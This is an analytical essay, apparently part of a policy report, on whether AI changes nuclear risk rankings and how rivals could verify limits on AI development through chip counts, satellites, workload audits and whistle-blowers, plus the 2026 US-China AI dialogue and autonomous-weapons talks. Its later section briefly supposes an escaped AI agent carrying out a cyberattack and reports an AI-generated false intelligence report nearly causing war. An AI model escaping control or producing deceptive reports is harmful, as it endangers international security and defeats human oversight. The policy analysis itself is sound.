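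If Fearon is wrong, it makes little sense to rank the risks from AI and nuclear war separately. LawAI argues that AI able to threaten nuclear deterrence would gravely endanger international security, whoever built it. An American government that accepted this would have reason to want Chinese missile submarines to stay hidden, even while it tried to stay ahead of China in AI. A rival confident in its deterrent has less reason to strike early, though this position would be hard to explain to voters.

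The 2022 forecasting tournament gives a rough idea of how much this could change the ranking. Both the specialists and the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at a little over five times the chance from nuclear war. AI would therefore have to make nuclear extinction more than six times as likely before it added as much risk through nuclear war as it posed directly, though the forecasters may already have counted some of this effect in their nuclear estimates. For someone concerned only with extinction, AI's effect on deterrence is more likely to strengthen the case for working on AI than to put nuclear war first. Nuclear war ranks higher for someone who also counts disasters from which humanity would recover, because it could kill hundreds of millions of people without killing everyone.

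Bad advice from AI models costs less to address than either of the larger risks. Before any nuclear planner uses a model, an army can test it by repeating questions, imposing deadlines and changing the countries involved. The army doesn't need to know whether a superintelligence could find submarines to run these tests. If the war games exaggerate the danger, the army will have lost only some money and a few months.

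## Can rivals check each other's restraint?

An army can test its own AI before using it in nuclear planning, but not a rival's. Verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, has often determined what rivals could agree on. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections inside one another's territory.

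### What makes a limit checkable

A limit is easiest to check when it covers something that inspectors can count, that outsiders can see, and that a cheating country would need years to rebuild. Long-range missiles meet these conditions fairly well. Satellites can photograph silos and submarines in port, and a country that has destroyed its missiles cannot quickly replace them. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. As Fujimoto and Benz explain, inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, which were configured differently on the two missiles.

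Biological agents meet almost none of the conditions. A small frozen sample is enough to restart production, the equipment used to make them also makes vaccines, and a laboratory that destroys its stock can grow more within weeks. The Soviet Union could therefore hide a huge programme while belonging to a treaty that banned it.

AI falls between the two. Inspectors can count advanced chips, and satellites can see the largest data centres. Chips are also slow to replace, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones. But anyone with access to a model can copy it, and the same chips can be used to serve customers or to train a forbidden model. There is also no equivalent of the neutron detector that could show both sides how dangerous a model is. Most proposals for verifying limits on AI therefore work by verifying limits on chips.

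### The price of being inspected

Inspections can also help an enemy. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is finding a level of monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance but not so much that it threatens a state's security.

Suppose a government would gain 30 by breaking an agreement undetected, but lose 20 if caught. Inspections will deter it only if they are more than 60 per cent likely to catch it. If the agreement is worth 10 to each government, but inspections that thorough would reveal secrets worth 15, neither will sign. An inspection method that caught cheats just as often but revealed secrets worth only 5 would make the agreement possible.

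In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would expose military and commercial secrets without reliably catching cheats. Inspecting AI projects raises similar problems. An inspector who can examine a model closely may be able to steal it. A complete list of data centres would also show rivals what to attack, which matters a great deal if they are threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

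The neutron detector suggests a solution, because inspectors could use it to answer their question while learning little else. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty caused by a change of leader or unrest at home can also make rivals more willing to agree. Those that had expected deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive inspections, while those that had relied on informal understandings may choose one with light monitoring.

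### The main proposals

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that inspectors could start counting chips immediately but that most other methods needed years of research. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, thought whistle-blower programmes were ready too, but expected that cheats could get round most technical methods until research had progressed substantially. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware methods and found that those most needed for a treaty were the least mature. The table combines their assessments.

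| Method | Readiness | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips at declared data centres and install cameras | Ready now | Chips that nobody declared |
| Satellites and electricity records reveal undeclared data centres | Ready now for large sites | Small sites, and what the chips are computing |
| Chips prove their location by how fast they answer distant servers | Needs engineering but no new science | Chips whose secret keys a cheat has extracted |
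| Chips count their own operations | Needs 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread | Older chips without a secure counter |
| Inspectors re-run samples of declared training | Needs research, and computers that both sides trust | Work on undeclared chips |
| Whistle-blowers and interviews | Ready now | Small, loyal teams |

### Finding hidden chips

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from Epoch to show that existing chips are harder to track than new ones. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch could trace 15.7 million to an owner but had linked only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further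 work could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can find the largest sites. In one study, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their threshold of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think a government making a real effort to hide even 100,000 chips would find it difficult, though it might be possible.

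Whether a hidden site matters depends on the limit set for training runs. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, while other proposals set the limit at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit if every chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Hidden H100s | Limit of 10²⁴ | Limit of 10²⁵ | Limit of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
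| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

Rivals could rely heavily on satellites to enforce a limit of 10²⁷ operations on training runs, because a site too small for satellites to find would need years to exceed it. Satellites would help little with a limit of 10²⁴, which a site of 1,000 chips could exceed in under two weeks. The draft treaty therefore depends on a nearly complete count of chips. The looser limit is easier to check, but it allows training runs a thousand times larger, and better algorithms would undermine it sooner.

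### Checking what known chips are doing

An agreement that let data centres keep working would also need a way to check what they were doing. A data centre could keep a record of its work, and inspectors could re-run a random sample of jobs to see whether the results matched the record. If 5 per cent of the recorded jobs were false and re-running a false job always exposed it, inspectors who re-ran 50 jobs would have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one false one. In practice, a cheat would try to design false records that passed the test. The inspectors would also need computers that neither government could use to spy on the other.

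Another method is to limit the connections between chips. Groups of perhaps 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside. Each group could still run models to answer customers' questions, but combining groups for a large training run would be inefficient. Ansari notes, however, that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, so this limit may become less effective. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a group of chips, so that inspectors could compare the record with the declared work.

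Chips that monitored themselves would reduce the need for inspectors. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to help engineers find faults, so they offer little protection against an owner who wants to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that secure counters would take between five and a half and eight years to develop and spread. If chip companies began now, the counters would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless governments delay it. An agreement made soon would therefore have to rely on people inside the data centres.

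Scher and Thiergart are hopeful that rivals can check each other's restraint, because physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, they can ask for the power to be cut and check that it stays off. A complete halt is therefore easier to verify than a slowdown, at least at known sites. This helps MacAskill's proposed one-month pause, but only if governments are willing to cut off customers who use the same chips.

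Waiting could also make verification harder. Chip production is easy to monitor while so few companies dominate it, but Ansari expects this to become more difficult. China is buying few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to import while it develops its own industry. If it succeeds, inspectors will need access to Chinese chip factories as well as to TSMC's. American export controls may therefore help verification now, by keeping most chips in a few countries, but hinder it later.

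### People who might talk

A large secret project needs many people to keep quiet. If 200 people know about a violation and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 87 per cent. With 20 people, it falls to 18 per cent. It is also 18 per cent if 200 people know but each has only a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting the violation, perhaps because the government threatens their families.

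Baker and colleagues hope to combine six largely independent methods: features inside chips, two kinds of external monitoring device, whistle-blowers, interviews and national intelligence. If three methods each had a 50 per cent chance of missing a violation and their failures were independent, all three would miss it 12.5 per cent of the time. But a government that frightened its staff into silence would weaken both whistle-blowing and interviews.

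Human sources matter most for verifying the limits on research that a long halt would need. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants and reviews of training code. He says some are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

### What the United States and China have agreed

No agreement between the two governments includes any of these checks. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not say how much AI could contribute to the warnings and advice behind that decision.

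In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue talking about AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials had already discussed AI during trade talks. According to War on the Rocks (2026), the American account of the summit announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, while the Chinese account said that AI must remain under human control. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

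Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. One likely reason to use the channel is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country.

Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent as saying in November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The leaders discussed AI, but it is unclear whether the promised round of the dialogue took place. Press accounts of the summit do not mention a separate session or an agreed procedure for testing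 or incident reports.

Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA notes that none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement. By contrast, Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin signed up to a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

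Without a text, nobody can be sure what the understanding covers. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent refers first to "any military decisions" and later says that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much weaker, because it would allow a general to order an offensive and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. Even the first version would allow an officer to approve a machine's recommendations without time to check them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments defined which decisions people must make.

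### The autonomous weapons conference

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 and gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Anews reports that the group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

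The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block an agreement. Campaigners blamed Russia for most of the obstruction, and WFTV reports that they also accused the United States of opposing stronger language. Most countries want to go further, and in October 163 states had supported a call in a UN committee to negotiate an instrument. They could write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel landmines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and they might stay out of a new treaty too.

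A binding treaty would still be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count drones, but whether a drone waits for a person's approval before attacking may depend on a software setting that an army could change overnight. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, distinguishes between limiting capabilities that others can monitor and ruling out dangerous behaviour. A requirement for human control is a rule about behaviour. Inspectors might check compliance afterwards from records of who approved each attack, but an army at war would be reluctant to share them. A ban on weapons designed without any means of human control would be somewhat easier to check, because inspectors could examine the equipment.

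### Promises without checks

War on the Rocks treats the American and Chinese arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make accidents and misunderstandings between rivals less likely. The arrangements don't limit either country's AI or require inspectors. The best-known confidence-building measure is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. President Barack Obama used it in 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. That warning shows that a hotline can carry a message in a tense period, but not that the other government will act on it.

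AI gives rivals new reasons to talk quickly. War on the Rocks reports that in the spring of 2026 a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China. A call could expose such an error before either side acted. It would help less after a cyberattack, because a government that had ordered the attack could claim that an escaped AI agent was responsible. The claim would be more believable if the caller supplied the technical details needed to stop the agent, but this might reveal secrets about the model.

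Some critics object that talks can become a substitute for security. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington protects the arms-control process by overlooking violations and keeps its own promises long after its opponents have broken theirs. This objection is serious for an unverified limit on AI training, since the side that kept it could fall behind, but weak for a hotline, which doesn't require either side to give up anything. The promise of human control is in between. A side gives up little by making it if its generals already want people to make the decisions, but more if automation would let them act faster than the enemy.

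Campaigners worry that talks will replace limits. After the Geneva conference, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had settled for talking about autonomous weapons "for the 14th year". His complaint is fair about Geneva, because governments can cite the new two-year process as a reason to wait while their armies buy more of the weapons. But talks replace a limit only if governments would otherwise have agreed to one, and Russia and the United States were resisting a binding treaty anyway. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that September's modest results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

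The Cold War record also suggests that modest measures do not necessarily prevent stronger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline in June 1963 and signed the ban on most nuclear tests that August. But confidence-building measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, the year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. Other countries may at least take such a withdrawal as a warning that something has changed.

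The new dialogue could help prepare for limits that neither government accepts today. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes for verification. American and Chinese engineers could each let the other side count the chips in one unimportant data centre, then try to cheat and see whether the inspectors notice. Neither country would have to slow down, and both would learn how much information an inspection reveals.
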